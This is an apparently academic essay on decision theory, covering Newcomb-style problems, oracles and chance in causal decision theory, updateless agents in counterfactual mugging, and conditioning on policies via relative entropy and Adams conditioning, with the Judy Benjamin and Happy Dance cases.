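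| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Value using chances | Value using credences conditional on betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | $100 | $0 | $50 | $1 |
| Bet on tails | $0 | $50 | $25 | $49.50 |

In one version of the game, the agent has to bet and chooses only the side. Its credence in tails is then 99%, and under Lewis's exception for inadmissible evidence it should bet on tails. In the other version, the agent may also decline to bet, for a payoff of $0, so the informant's figure is now conditional on the agent's act of betting. Lewis's causal rule uses unconditional credences in the dependency hypotheses, to stop the agent from treating its own act as evidence. Price takes the unconditional credence in heads to be one half, so under this rule the agent should bet on heads.

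The bet is free, so a sensible agent will bet anyway, and the option to decline shouldn't matter. Price concludes that every answer is awkward for Lewis:

- Betting on heads in both versions goes against Lewis's own view of inadmissible evidence.
- Betting on tails in both versions goes against Lewis's causal rule when the agent may decline.
- Betting on tails when the agent has to bet, and on heads when it may decline, means that the agent changes sides because of an option it has no reason to take.

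Price also tries a version closer to Lewis's text, in which dependency hypotheses specify chances. The only such hypothesis here is that the coin is fair whatever the agent does. The value of a bet is then what the agent expects from making it with a fair coin, and the agent could calculate this expectation from either the chances or the informant's report. If it uses the report, it bets on tails, but it is again treating its act as evidence.

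This has larger consequences in a game modeled on Newcomb's problem. An opaque box will contain $1,000,000 if a fair coin lands tails at midnight, and nothing if it lands heads. The agent may also take the usual $1,000. The informant says that the coin lands tails for 99% of the people who take one box and heads for 99% of those who take both. If the expected values are based on this report, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. The formula then supports one-boxing, although Lewis devised it to support two-boxing.

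Lewis thought cases of foreknowledge "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems" and set them aside. Price objects that Lewis can't do this consistently, because Lewis's view of inadmissible evidence already implies how an agent in such a case should bet.

### Hall's expert and Price's remedy

Ned Hall avoids the exception by denying that any evidence is inadmissible. According to Hall, chance should guide credence because it works like an expert who is good at judging what a given piece of evidence shows, rather than one who simply knows a lot. An agent should therefore match its credence in X to the chance of X conditional on all its evidence. In the betting game, the chance of tails is 99% given the informant's report and that the agent bets.

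Conditioning the chances on the evidence is not enough to get this result, because someone could insist that the chance of tails remains one half whatever an informant says. Price points out that Hall gets the result by definition, since Hall counts something as chance only if it responds to evidence as an expert would.

Price proposes to treat causation in the same way, so that B depends causally on A if and only if an expert advising an agent on whether to bring about A would give P(B|A) a different value from P(B). In the version with the midnight coin, taking one box makes tails more likely according to the expert, so the choice counts as influencing the coin. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, it counts as influencing what the predictor put in the box. CDT then recommends one-boxing, as EDT does.

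Price doesn't insist on this new meaning of "cause". One could keep the ordinary meaning and accept that CDT has exceptions, just as Lewis accepts exceptions to the Principal Principle. Price objects to someone who keeps the ordinary meaning and allows no exceptions. Price compares this person to a gambler who keeps betting on heads, sees the people who bet on tails get rich, and tells them they were irrational to give up an equal chance of a larger prize.

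Two-boxers can reply that the comparison is unfair. Someone who bet on tails and won would have got nothing by betting on heads. But someone who took one box and found the million would have had another $1,000 by taking both, since the money was there. A causal decision theorist could therefore bet on tails in the first game and still take both boxes in the second. Price answers that the claim about what taking both boxes would have yielded is itself in dispute. If the choice influences the coin, a person who won the million by taking one box would probably not have won it by taking two.

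The smoking problem is a more obvious difficulty, because Price's definition seems to imply that smoking causes people to have the gene. Price responds with the tickle defence. The gene affects the choice through the urge to smoke, which the agent can notice before choosing. Once the agent has taken the urge into account, smoking gives it no further evidence about the gene. The defence works only for agents that know their own desires well enough, and Lewis thought decision theory should also advise agents that don't.

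Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, turn the proposal into a dilemma with a case from the philosopher Michael Dummett. Someone finds that an envelope never contains a bill when they say "Click!" before opening it, and they can find no ordinary explanation. If saying the word costs a small amount, a causal decision theorist will call it a waste, because the letter is already in the envelope. But they have to explain how they know that saying the word isn't a cause. If they rely on a rule such as "causes never come after their effects", they have to explain why rational action should always respect that rule. If they instead define a cause as whatever it is rational to use as a means, they first have to know whether saying "Click!" is rational.

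This is a good objection to anyone who thinks the meaning of "cause" settles Newcomb's problem. But Price's own definition has a similar limitation. It ties causation to the conditional credences that EDT uses, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts that those credences should guide choice.

### Holding the coin's result fixed

Gallow argues in *Decision and foreknowledge* that causal decision theorists can deal with oracles without changing the meaning of "chance" or "cause". Suppose you refuse a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads. It seems certain that you would have won if you had taken the bet, even though your chance of winning was only one half. Sidney Morgenbesser first noticed this. Gallow's explanation is that we hold the result of the toss fixed because taking the bet wouldn't have influenced the coin.

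In Gallow's main example, a bet on a fair coin costs $50 and pays $150 if the coin lands heads, and an oracle has reported that it will land tails. If the agent uses the chances, the bet is worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × (−$50) = $25, so the agent takes a bet it knows it will lose. If the agent holds the result fixed, the bet is worth −$50 and the agent declines. Both calculations are causal, but they differ in what the agent holds fixed.

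Holding the result fixed also weakens Price's argument. Suppose the agent may decline to bet and gives a credence of *b* to betting. Its unconditional credence in heads is then not one half but

0.01 × *b* + 0.5 × (1 − *b*) = 0.5 − 0.49*b*.

Betting on tails is worth more when the agent's unconditional credence in heads falls below 1/3, which happens once *b*, its credence that it will bet, exceeds about 34%. Because the bet is free, an agent that expects to act rationally will be nearly certain that it will bet. Betting on heads is then worth about $1 and betting on tails about $49.50, so the agent bets on tails in both versions, using only unconditional credences. In the version with the midnight coin, the same agent takes both boxes, because it gets the extra $1,000 however the coin lands. So a CDT agent can treat the two games differently, as the two-boxer's reply required. Price might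 object that an agent can't assign credences to its own acts while it is deliberating. But then the agent may have no unconditional credence in heads either, and Lewis's rule doesn't imply that it should bet on heads.

The reply is harder to accept when the act does affect the outcome. In another of Gallow's cases, a pauper has a 90% chance of surviving a battle with armour and a 10% chance without it. The armour would cost the pauper's life savings, which matter a tenth as much as survival. An oracle says that the pauper will survive. Let *c* be the pauper's credence that they will buy the armour. In Gallow's version of CDT, buying has a value of 9 + *c* and not buying has a value of 11 − 9*c*, so the pauper should buy if *c* is above 20% and keep the money if it is below.

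The reason is that a pauper who buys the armour will think it probably saved their life, and one who doesn't will think it unnecessary. Gallow thinks it is a defect for advice to depend in this way on what the agent expects to do, though one that CDT already has in cases without oracles. On Hall's view, the oracle's report raises the chance of survival to 1 with or without armour, so the pauper keeps the money. CDT's advice can therefore depend on whether the chances take the oracle's report into account.

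Christopher Hitchcock has suggested that the agent should suppose the act first and take its evidence into account afterwards. Gallow tests this with two wrapped gifts, one for the agent and one for its sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. The agent has to put a purely decorative sticker on one of them, and at first it considers all four combinations of contents and sticker equally likely. An oracle then reports that the gift with the sticker will contain the toy.

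Standard CDT first updates on the report, which leaves two possibilities. Moving the sticker doesn't change what is in the gifts, so the agent has an even chance of getting the toy wherever it puts the sticker. On Hitchcock's rule, the agent first supposes it puts the sticker on its own gift, which leaves it equally likely to have the toy or the coal. It then adds the oracle's report, which rules out the coal. If it instead supposes it puts the sticker on its sister's gift, the report rules out its having the toy. On this rule, the two acts have values of 1 and 0, so the agent should put the sticker on its own gift, although the contents were settled long ago. Gallow thinks causal decision theorists should reject this advice for the same reason they take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

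### Chances before and after the prediction

Elstein and Williams give chance a more direct role. They hold that the probability of B, when an agent supposes A as counterfactual, should be the agent's expectation of the conditional chance of B given A:

P(B, supposing A) = Σ *x* × P(Ch(B|A) = *x*).

For example, if an agent thinks a treatment is equally likely to have an 80% or a 40% chance of working, the probability that it works, supposing the agent takes it, is 60%. The rule makes no exception for oracles, and Elstein and Williams don't want one, because an investigator who tests explanations of an explosion has to set aside the knowledge that it happened. They leave open what an agent with an oracle should do.

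The formula must specify the time at which the chances are taken, and in Newcomb's problem that time determines which act it recommends. Just before the predictor acts, the chance that the opaque box will be full is 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing. With these chances, the formula gives the same values as EDT and favours one-boxing. After the predictor has acted, the chance that the box is full is 1 if the money is there and 0 if it isn't, whatever the agent does. The agent doesn't know which, so its expectation of this chance is its credence *p* that the box is full. Since *p* is the same for both acts, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing.

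The formula takes the expectation using the agent's present credences, before the agent supposes anything about its act, so the later chances do not favour one-boxing merely because it is evidence that the box is full. Conditioning those credences on the act as well would give EDT's answer.

So using the formula for counterfactual supposition doesn't by itself commit anyone to two-boxing. That also requires the claim that an agent should use the chances that hold just before it acts. Elstein and Williams accept this claim for decisions because they think a choice is about what difference an act makes given how things stand at the time.

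They think other purposes call for earlier chances. If someone in the same room claims to have heard thunder, you might doubt it because you would have heard it too. This reasoning relies on the chances at a time when there could still have been lightning. By the time the person supposedly heard the thunder, it was already settled that there had been no lightning, so they could only have been hallucinating, and you probably wouldn't have shared the hallucination.

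Using chances from an earlier time can also bring in events that the act doesn't cause. In another of their examples, a boy called Rhodri is locked in a tower. He could have drugged the guards yesterday but didn't. If we use today's chances, an escape attempt would almost certainly fail. If we use yesterday's, it would probably succeed, because Rhodri was much more likely to try today if he had drugged the guards first. Yesterday's chances don't help Rhodri decide what to do now, because trying to escape won't cause the guards to be drugged.

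The smoking problem has the same structure. Before the agent was conceived, nothing had settled whether it would have the gene. If the chances at that time match the credences in Schwarz's version, they favour abstaining, so an agent that uses them abstains for no good reason. Anyone who takes one box because of early chances therefore needs a reason to use chances from before the prediction in Newcomb's problem but not chances from before the gene was settled in the smoking problem, and the dates don't provide one. One possible reason is that the prediction depends on how the agent chooses and the gene doesn't, but that reason is about dependence rather than timing.

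A single fixed time doesn't always work either. Suppose that Rhodri might have tried to escape on any day last week, and that the guards were alert every day. If we use Sunday's chances, he may have drugged the guards before a later attempt. If we use Friday's, he can't have tried on Monday. Elstein and Williams conclude that the relevant time has to vary with how the supposition comes true. An updateless agent faces a similar problem when its policy covers acts at many times.

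### What both rules agree on once the chances are known

Bradley argues that EDT and CDT have less to disagree about when the agent knows the relevant chances. The argument starts from a rule that Bradley thinks nearly everyone who works on decisions under risk already assumes. If two acts can each lead only to the same good outcome or the same bad one, and the agent knows the conditional chances, it should choose the act that gives the good outcome the higher chance.

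Suppose the agent is certain that the chance of X given A is *c*. Its conditional credence P(X|A) should then also be *c*, because credence should follow known chance. Bradley proves that the probability of X when the agent supposes A, in whatever way its decision theory requires, must be *c* as well. If the suppositional probabilities differed from the conditional chances, the agent would, in some possible choice, prefer the act with the lower chance of the good outcome. So when the agent is certain of the conditional chances, an act's evidential value equals its causal value.

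This doesn't resolve Newcomb's problem, because an agent that chooses after the prediction doesn't know the chances. If it were certain that the opaque box was full, EDT and CDT would both value one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,001,000. If it were certain that the box was empty, they would value them at $0 and $1,000. The rules differ only in how they weight these two cases. EDT uses credences conditional on the act and CDT doesn't, so they disagree about whether the agent's act should count as evidence of what the chances are.

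Before the prediction, by contrast, the agent can know the conditional chances exactly, and if it does, both rules favour one-boxing. Many causal decision theorists already accept that an agent should bind itself to take one box if it can still influence the prediction.

Bradley's result assumes that an agent certain of X must be certain that the present chance of X is 1. Oracles seem to violate this assumption. In an example that Bradley credits to Arif Ahmed, armour improves your chances of surviving a battle, but an infallible oracle says you will either survive without it or die wearing it. Bradley replies that if anyone could have such access to the future, the present chances would have to reflect it. This is close to Hall's view, and an agent that accepts it doesn't face a conflict between chance and evidence in Price's game either. People who think the coin in that game remains fair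 will reject the assumption. *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* raises a related problem for causal graphs, because even an agent certain of the chances may have foreknowledge that makes its act evidence about things the act doesn't affect.

The assumption also fails for anyone who uses out-of-date chances. When Omega asks for $100, the agent is certain that the coin landed tails, but before the toss the chance of tails was one half. Bradley's argument therefore can't show that this agent should go by the earlier chance.

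### Is an updateless agent just using early chances?

An updateless agent pays Omega because it evaluates paying from a point of view before the toss. This might suggest that the theory is ordinary decision theory with early chances. Early chances alone aren't enough, since the agent pays only on tails, and so the chance of tails given that act is 1 at any time. But suppose the agent evaluates the policy of paying by the chances that held before both the toss and Omega's prediction. The policy is then worth $4,950, as it is on the prior. (This treats Omega's prediction as perfect.)

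The agent can do this calculation without disregarding what it has seen. Even when certain that the coin landed tails, it can remain certain that the chance of tails was one half. So an agent that updates in the normal way can do what an updateless agent does in counterfactual mugging, as long as it evaluates policies by early chances.

The same problem can be posed with a fact of mathematics instead of a coin. Omega works out the 10^100th decimal digit of pi, which the agent cannot calculate. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays $10,000, provided the agent would have paid had the digit been even. An agent that knows nothing about this digit should presumably have a prior credence of one half that it is even. On that prior, the policy of paying is again worth $4,950, so an updateless agent pays.

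But the chance that the digit is even was always 1 if it is even and 0 if it is odd, never one half. This is because chances obey the probability axioms, which give probability 1 to whatever is true in every possible case, and facts about the digits of pi are true in every possible case. When Omega asks for the money, an agent that updates learns that the digit is even, and therefore that the chance was always 1. It then values paying at −$100, no matter how early the chances it uses are.

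Elstein and Williams's formula helps to explain the difference because it contains both a credence function, P, and a chance function, Ch. An agent can use either its prior or its updated credences, with either early chances (before the toss and the prediction) or late chances (after both). For each combination, the table gives the value of the policy of paying minus the value of refusing.

| Credences | Chances | Coin | Digit of pi |
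|---|---|---|---|
| Updated | Late | −$100 | −$100 |
| Updated | Early | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Prior | Late | −$50 | −$50 |
| Prior | Early | $4,950 | $4,950 |

An agent with updated credences and early chances pays in the coin case but not in the pi case. An agent with prior credences and late chances refuses in both, because its policy can't change a prediction Omega has already made. On the prior, Omega asks with probability one half, and paying then loses $100, so a policy of paying loses $50 on average. Going back to the prior therefore isn't enough either. The agent also has to let the prediction vary with its policy, through early chances or in some other way.

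It also matters that the agent doesn't condition on its evidence afterwards. Hitchcock's rule starts from the prior too, but if the agent supposes the policy of paying and then conditions on Omega's request, it excludes every case in which it receives $10,000, and paying is again worth −$100.

One might object to giving a mathematical fact a credence of one half. If credences obey the probability axioms over all the cases that are really possible, an ideal reasoner's credence about the digit is always 1 or 0, as is the chance. Such a reasoner then has no reason to pay in the pi case if the digit is even. An agent with limited computing power needs a wider set of cases, some of them impossible, and has to decide how likely each one is. Dai left this job to the "mathematical intuition subroutine".

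A defender of early chances could similarly say that, in some broader sense, the digit had a "chance" of one half before anyone calculated it. On Hall's view, this might be the opinion of an expert who hasn't done the calculation. But no physical process fixes this chance, and it would be hard to distinguish from the credence of a reasoner who doesn't know the answer. The proposal would explain early chances by prior credences, when the aim was to do the reverse.

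Even the agreement in the coin case can fail if the world is deterministic. If the past and the laws of nature determine every coin toss, then on a strict understanding of chance, this coin's chance of landing tails was always one. An agent that knew this and used early chances would refuse to pay, just as in the pi case. One can avoid this by allowing chances between zero and one in a deterministic world, as physicists seem to do in statistical mechanics, but Meacham argues that Lewis's theory is incompatible with such chances. The updateless agent doesn't need to resolve this, because its credence before the toss can be one half whether or not the world is deterministic.

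The choice between chance and credence therefore mainly divides causal decision theorists from one another. They can use early or late chances in Newcomb's problem, and with an oracle they can follow the chances or hold the result fixed. The choice doesn't separate them from evidential decision theorists when the agent knows the chances, because the two rules then agree. It doesn't separate updateless agents from updating ones either. Both can use early chances and still disagree about the digit of pi, because the updateless agent keeps a credence of one half about something it now knows.

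## Conditioning on a policy with only a probability distribution

An agent's prior contains the probability of each observation, of each act given each observation, and of each outcome given both. If the agent could work out from these probabilities what would happen under a policy, it would not need a ranking of worlds, early chances or a theory of causes. Garrabrant and Demski tried this approach in 2017 on some very small examples.

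### The Happy Dance problem

In *The Happy Dance Problem*, an agent may receive a pile of money. If it does, it can do a happy dance, which it finds embarrassing. The money is worth $1,000 to the agent if it doesn't dance and $900 if it does. Nobody predicts anything, and the dance has no effect on whether the money comes, so the agent should plan not to dance. However, its prior gives a high probability to dancing. The last two columns of the table show what happens when the agent conditions on each policy, written as a material conditional.

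| World | Worth | Prior | Given "if money, dance" | Given "if money, no dance" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no money | $0 | 0.5 | 0.556 | 0.833 |
| money, no dance | $1,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.167 |
| money and dance | $900 | 0.4 | 0.444 | 0 |
| Expected value | | $460 | $400 | $166.67 |

"If money, dance" is false only in the world with money and no dance. Conditioning on it rules out that world, which has probability 0.1, and divides the other probabilities by 0.9. Conditioning on "if money, no dance" rules out the world with money and a dance, which has probability 0.4, and divides the rest by 0.6. The expected payoffs are $400 and $166.67 respectively, so the agent dances.

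Each conditional rules out only worlds where the money came, so supposing either policy makes the money less likely. Supposing the policy of not dancing makes the money much less likely, because the agent thought it would probably dance if the money came.

Both policies lower the probability of money, which is suspicious. If the agent has exactly one of two policies, the prior probability of money must be a weighted average of the probabilities given each policy, so it can't be higher than both. Here the prior is 0.5 and the other two are 0.444 and 0.167. The material conditionals can break this rule because they overlap. Both are true in every world without money, so neither picks out the worlds where the agent has a particular policy.

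The advice also depends on what the agent already expects to do. Let *h* be its credence that it will dance if it gets the money. If the chance of getting the money is 50%, dancing has an expected value of 900*h*/(1 + *h*) dollars and not dancing has an expected value of 1000(1 − *h*)/(2 − *h*) dollars. Dancing has the higher value if *h* is above about 54%. The agent therefore gets a reason to do whatever it expects to do.

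In counterfactual mugging, the same method leads the agent to do the opposite of what it expects. Suppose the agent is 80% confident that it would pay Omega, and so assigns 80% probability to receiving $10,000 if the coin lands heads. Its expected value is $4,400 conditional on "if asked, pay" and about $6,667 conditional on "if asked, refuse", so it refuses. If it is only 20% confident that it would pay, the values are $1,650 and about $1,111, so it pays. This happens because both conditionals rule out only tails worlds, where the agent can't win anything, and conditioning on the less expected act rules out more of them, which raises the expected value more.

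### Changing the prior as little as possible

Garrabrant starts from a different idea. To suppose that it does *a* given *o*, the agent should move to new credences Q on which it is certain to do *a* upon observing *o*, and Q should otherwise stay as close as possible to the prior P. This requires a measure of closeness. The usual one is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or relative entropy:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(*i*) log(Q(*i*)/P(*i*)),

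where the sum runs over the possible cases *i*. It is zero when Q and P are the same and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric, because D(Q‖P) weights each case by its new probability and D(P‖Q) weights it by its old one. D(P‖Q) is also infinite whenever Q gives zero to a case that P considers possible, so an agent that uses it has to approach certainty as a limit. Garrabrant considers three definitions:

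1. Q minimises D(Q‖P) among credences with Q(*a*|*o*) = 1.
2. Q minimises D(P‖Q) among credences with Q(*a*|*o*) = *x*, and *x* then goes to 1.
3. Q minimises D(P‖Q) among credences with Q(*o* and not *a*) = *x*, and *x* then goes to 0.

All of these agree with ordinary conditioning when the agent supposes an ordinary event, but they don't all agree when it supposes "*a* given *o*".

Let R be the material conditional "not *o*, or *a*". Definition 1 requires Q to put no probability outside R, and for any such Q,

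D(Q‖P) = D(Q‖P(·|R)) + log(1/P(R)).

The last term does not depend on which Q the agent picks. The term before it is zero only if Q is the prior conditioned on R, so definition 1 is conditioning on the material conditional. Definition 3 gives the same result. It assigns a total probability of *x* to the worlds outside R and 1 − *x* to the worlds inside, and D(P‖Q) is smallest when Q divides each share in the same proportions as the prior. As *x* goes to zero, Q approaches the prior conditioned on R.

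Definition 2 behaves differently. The divergence D(P‖Q) over observations and acts splits into two parts, one for how far the probabilities of the observations move and one for how far the probabilities of the acts move given each observation:

D(P‖Q) = D(P_obs‖Q_obs) + Σ P(*o*′) × D(P(acts|*o*′)‖Q(acts|*o*′)).

The constraint affects only the probabilities of acts given *o*. Meeting it moves Q away from P, but the resulting distance has the fixed weight P(*o*), so changing the probability of *o* can't reduce it. The closest Q therefore keeps P's probabilities for all observations, for acts given every other observation, and for what follows given both *o* and *a*.

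Splitting D(Q‖P) in the same way gives Q(*o*′) as the weight instead. Making the observation *o* less likely then reduces the divergence needed to meet the constraint, which is why definition 1 lowers its probability.

Garrabrant's example has two observations and two acts, with a probability of 1/4 for each combination. Suppose the agent does *a*₁ given *o*₁. Definitions 1 and 3 remove the combination of *o*₁ with *a*₂ and share its probability equally among the other three, so the probability of *o*₁ falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Definition 2 moves the whole 1/4 to the combination of *o*₁ with *a*₁, so the probability of *o*₁ stays at 1/2 and the two combinations with *o*₂ stay at 1/4 each. Garrabrant prefers this result because the agent's choice of act shouldn't change how likely *o*₁ is.

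Conditioning on a policy also solves Happy Dance. The probability of money stays at 0.5 under both policies, so dancing is worth 0.5 × $900 = $450 and not dancing is worth 0.5 × $1,000 = $500. The agent doesn't dance, however strongly it expected to, as long as its prior gives some probability to each act.

### Judy Benjamin and Adams conditioning

Philosophers had already faced this choice of measures when they asked how someone should respond to learning a conditional. The standard case comes from van Fraassen's *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (1981). Judy Benjamin is lost on a war exercise with the Blue Army. The area has a Blue half and a Red half, each divided into a Headquarters area and a Second Company area, and she thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four. Before her radio fails, her own headquarters tells her that it can't be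 sure where she is, but that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Headquarters area.

| Area | Before the message | Minimising D(Q‖P) | Minimising D(P‖Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, Headquarters | 0.25 | 0.350 | 0.375 |
| Red, Second Company | 0.25 | 0.117 | 0.125 |
| Blue, Headquarters | 0.25 | 0.266 | 0.25 |
| Blue, Second Company | 0.25 | 0.266 | 0.25 |
| Blue territory in total | 0.5 | 0.533 | 0.5 |

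Most people think the message shouldn't affect Judy's credence that she is in Blue territory. Grove and Halpern (2013), in *Probability Update*, mention van Fraassen's informal surveys of lecture audiences, who overwhelmingly gave this answer. Minimising relative entropy in its usual direction raises that credence to about 0.53, and would raise it for any announced odds except even ones. Grove and Halpern ask whether Judy, if she knows that some such message is coming, should then become more confident that she is in Blue territory before she hears it. Van Fraassen suggested that the danger of being near the enemy's headquarters might be leading her into "wishful thinking".

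Douven and Romeijn, in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, set out what the intuitive answer requires. Judy should adopt the announced odds given Red, keep her probabilities conditional on each Red area and on Blue territory as they were, and keep her probability of Red. Adams conditioning, which Richard Bradley defined in 2005, does all of this. If someone's probabilities for B₁, …, Bₙ given A change from P(Bᵢ|A) to Q(Bᵢ|A), then for every proposition C,

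Q(C) = P(C|not A) × P(not A) + Σ P(C|A and Bᵢ) × Q(Bᵢ|A) × P(A).

Douven and Romeijn show that minimising D(P‖Q) gives exactly this result. If A is the observation *o* and Q makes the agent certain to do *a* given *o*, the formula becomes Garrabrant's definition 2. An updateless agent that follows this definition therefore uses Adams conditioning to suppose an act, whereas philosophers had used it to model learning.

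In their own example, Sarah and her sister Marian plan to have sundowners (drinks at sunset) at a hotel tomorrow. Sarah thinks it might rain but assumes they could then sit inside. Marian finds out that a wedding party will take over the inside if it rains, and tells Sarah, "If it rains tomorrow, we cannot have sundowners." Sarah should now give zero probability to having sundowners in the rain, but she has no reason to think rain less likely. Conditioning on the material conditional would lower her probability of rain. In general, conditioning on the material conditional "if A, then B" lowers the probability of A whenever A was uncertain and B wasn't already certain given A.

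### Certain and nearly certain conditionals

Van Fraassen gave an argument against the intuitive answer and credited it to Peter Williams. Suppose headquarters says that if Judy is in Red territory, she is certainly in the Headquarters area. This seems to mean that she isn't in the Red Second Company area. She can condition on that in the ordinary way, and her credence in Blue territory rises to 2/3. Someone who thinks her credence should stay at 1/2 for every other announcement has to accept that it suddenly jumps when the announced probability reaches 1.

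Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019), in *Learning From Conditionals*, accept the jump. They argue that someone who learns that B is certain given A has learned the material conditional, so the usual arguments for conditioning apply. Anyone who updated differently would accept a series of bets that loses for sure, and would expect to end up with less accurate credences. If B is only likely given A, they recommend minimising D(P‖Q), which doesn't change the probability of A. In their approach, Judy's credence in Red territory stays at 1/2 if the odds of B given A are a million to one, and falls to 1/3 if B is certain given A. Garrabrant's definitions 2 and 3 differ in the same way. Definition 2 approaches certainty through conditional probabilities just below 1, while definition 3 gradually excludes the event that the material conditional excludes.

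Eva and colleagues base their case for D(P‖Q) on accuracy. On the logarithmic score, the inaccuracy of credences Q in a world *w* is −log Q(*w*). Among the credences that meet the new constraint, those that minimise D(P‖Q) have the lowest expected inaccuracy, calculated with the old credences P. Eva and colleagues also want a method that agrees with Jeffrey conditioning, the accepted rule for uncertain evidence, which changes the probabilities of some exclusive possibilities and keeps everything conditional on them fixed. They show that D(P‖Q) is the only measure of its class that agrees with Jeffrey conditioning and also minimises expected inaccuracy on a suitable score. This is a reason to use D(P‖Q) in addition to its giving the popular answer about Judy.

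These are arguments about learning, and an agent that supposes a policy isn't learning anything. If a reliable informant told the agent in Happy Dance that it won't both get the money and fail to dance, this would rule out one way of getting the money. That is evidence against the money, so the agent should lower its credence in money to 0.444. An agent that adopts the policy of dancing makes the same conditional true by changing what it would do if it got the money, which gives it no evidence about whether it will get the money. So someone could agree with Eva and colleagues about learning certain conditionals and still use definition 2 for policies.

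Eva and colleagues can also explain why Sarah shouldn't change her mind about rain. When Marian speaks, Sarah learns both the material conditional and that something at the hotel would stop them from sitting inside, which she considers independent of the weather. If she conditions on both, her credence in rain stays the same. Günther and Trpin (2022), in *Bayesians Still Don't Learn from Conditionals*, object that the story doesn't mention this extra proposition, and that the proposition is itself a conditional much like the one Sarah is supposed to learn. The same objection would apply to an agent that tried to repair Happy Dance by adding a proposition about what it would do with the money.

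Grove and Halpern also enlarge the set of possibilities for Judy. They treat the message as a report of what headquarters believes. Judy considers every way headquarters might distribute its credence over the four areas, and her prior is uniform over the probabilities it might give to three of them. Under this prior, the probability headquarters gives to Blue is independent of the probability it gives to the Headquarters area conditional on Red. So when Judy conditions on the message and averages over the opinions headquarters might hold, her credence in Blue stays at 1/2 for any announced odds. This holds even if headquarters announces certainty, because Grove and Halpern take an announced probability of 1 to mean one extremely close to 1.

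Judy's original four probabilities don't determine this result. Grove and Halpern acknowledge that "uniform" depends on which quantities one spreads credence over, and that they also need assumptions about what other messages headquarters could have sent and how much Judy trusts it. For instance, if headquarters would have talked about Red territory only when it thought she was there, the message should make her think she probably is.

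Ordinary puzzles also show why an agent might need a larger space. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors. You pick door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat. If you condition only on "the car isn't behind door 3", you think doors 1 and 2 are equally likely. But you have learned that the host opened door 3, which is a different event, because if the car is behind door 1 the host could have opened door 2 instead. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Updating Probabilities*, show that conditioning on the smaller description gives the right answer only under quite special conditions. Minimising D(Q‖P) does still worse for more complex evidence, since outside special cases no way of filling in the larger space makes it agree with conditioning in that space. They report that Teddy Seidenfeld proved a similar result for messages like Judy's.

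The material conditional in Happy Dance leaves out too much in the same way. "The agent has a policy of dancing" implies "no money, or a dance", but "no money, or a dance" is also true in moneyless worlds where the agent would have refused to dance. Conditioning on the policy should remove those worlds too, but the prior doesn't distinguish them from moneyless worlds where the agent would have danced.

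Philosophers still disagree about Judy's case. Lukits (2014), in *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics*, argues that an intuitive approach to it supports the usual direction of relative entropy. Anubav Vasudevan defends that direction as a kind of charity, in which Judy assumes the report leaves out nothing relevant. McCutcheon (2019), in *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin*, examines this defence and adds an example that favours Douven and Romeijn. Vasudevan's reason doesn't apply to policies, because an agent choosing a policy doesn't learn it from an informant.

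### Conditionals that should change the probability of their antecedent

Keeping the probability of A fixed isn't always right even for learning. In a case from Douven and Romeijn, someone has shot a jeweller and someone has stolen a watch from the shop. Kate thinks Henry may be the thief but doubts that he could shoot anyone. An inspector tells her that if Henry robbed the jeweller, he also shot him. Kate should become less confident that Henry is the thief, and her credence that he shot the jeweller should stay the same. Adams conditioning would instead keep her credence that he is the thief fixed and raise her credence that he shot the jeweller.

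The probability can also go up. Harry is surprised to see Sue buying a ski outfit, and he doubts that she passed a recent exam. A friend then tells him that if she passed, her father will take her skiing. Harry should now think it more likely that she passed, because that would explain the outfit.

Douven and Romeijn respond with a more flexible measure of distance, in which each possibility has a weight that represents how reluctant the person is to change its probability. In one of their examples, Judy starts with a probability of 0.8 for Red territory, most of it for the Headquarters area, and learns that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Second Company area. With equal weights, her probability for Red falls to 0.71. If she is a hundred times more reluctant to change her probabilities for the two Second Company areas, it falls to 0.13. Douven and Romeijn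 don't say where the weights come from, and they suggest that choosing them may be a matter of skill.

Eva and colleagues want to use one measure for every case and let context determine the constraints. They propose that on learning "if A, then probably B", a person should raise the probability of A if B was more likely than not, lower it if B was less likely than not, and otherwise leave it unchanged. They base this on the example of a scientist who learns that one of her hypotheses makes a certain result probable. This should make her more confident in the hypothesis if she already expects the result, and less confident if she expects the opposite.

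Günther and Trpin show that this can give bad results. Bob's friend Laura often does a rain dance, and he learns that if it is sunny tomorrow, she will do one. Under the proposal, Bob should become more confident of sunshine because he already thinks she will probably dance. Harry should become less confident that Sue passed because he thought a ski trip unlikely. Günther and Trpin extend the proposal so that Harry can first take account of the ski outfit, but the extended version still fails for "if it rains, the match will be cancelled". Someone who learns this has no reason to revise the forecast, since the rain would cause the cancellation, not the reverse. They conclude that the proposal suits conditionals about evidence but not conditionals about causes.

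Happy Dance has the same structure as the rain dance. Suppose the agent never dances without money, so its prior probability of not dancing is 0.6. If it used this proposal to condition on almost certainly not dancing given money, it would assign a higher probability to money. It would then make the right choice, but partly because it thought that not dancing makes money more likely.

### The cost of leaving the observation alone

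For an updateless agent, holding the probability of the observation fixed has a serious drawback. With Adams conditioning, the expected utility of doing *a* given *o* is

P(not *o*) × E(U|not *o*) + P(*o*) × E(U|*o* and *a*),

where E stands for the expected value on the prior. Only the last factor depends on *a*. The agent will therefore choose whichever act has the highest expected utility given *o* and *a*, which is also what an agent following EDT chooses after updating on *o*. It never updates, but it acts as if it had.

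In transparent Newcomb, the agent compares taking one box with taking both on seeing two full boxes. The probability of seeing them is the same under either supposition, and taking both is worth $100 more when the agent does see them, so it takes both. Garrabrant points out the general problem that an agent of this kind believes it can never affect what it observes. In counterfactual mugging, Omega doesn't ask for anything on heads, so the agent calculates that paying can't affect what happens there and lowers its expected utility by $50. It therefore refuses.

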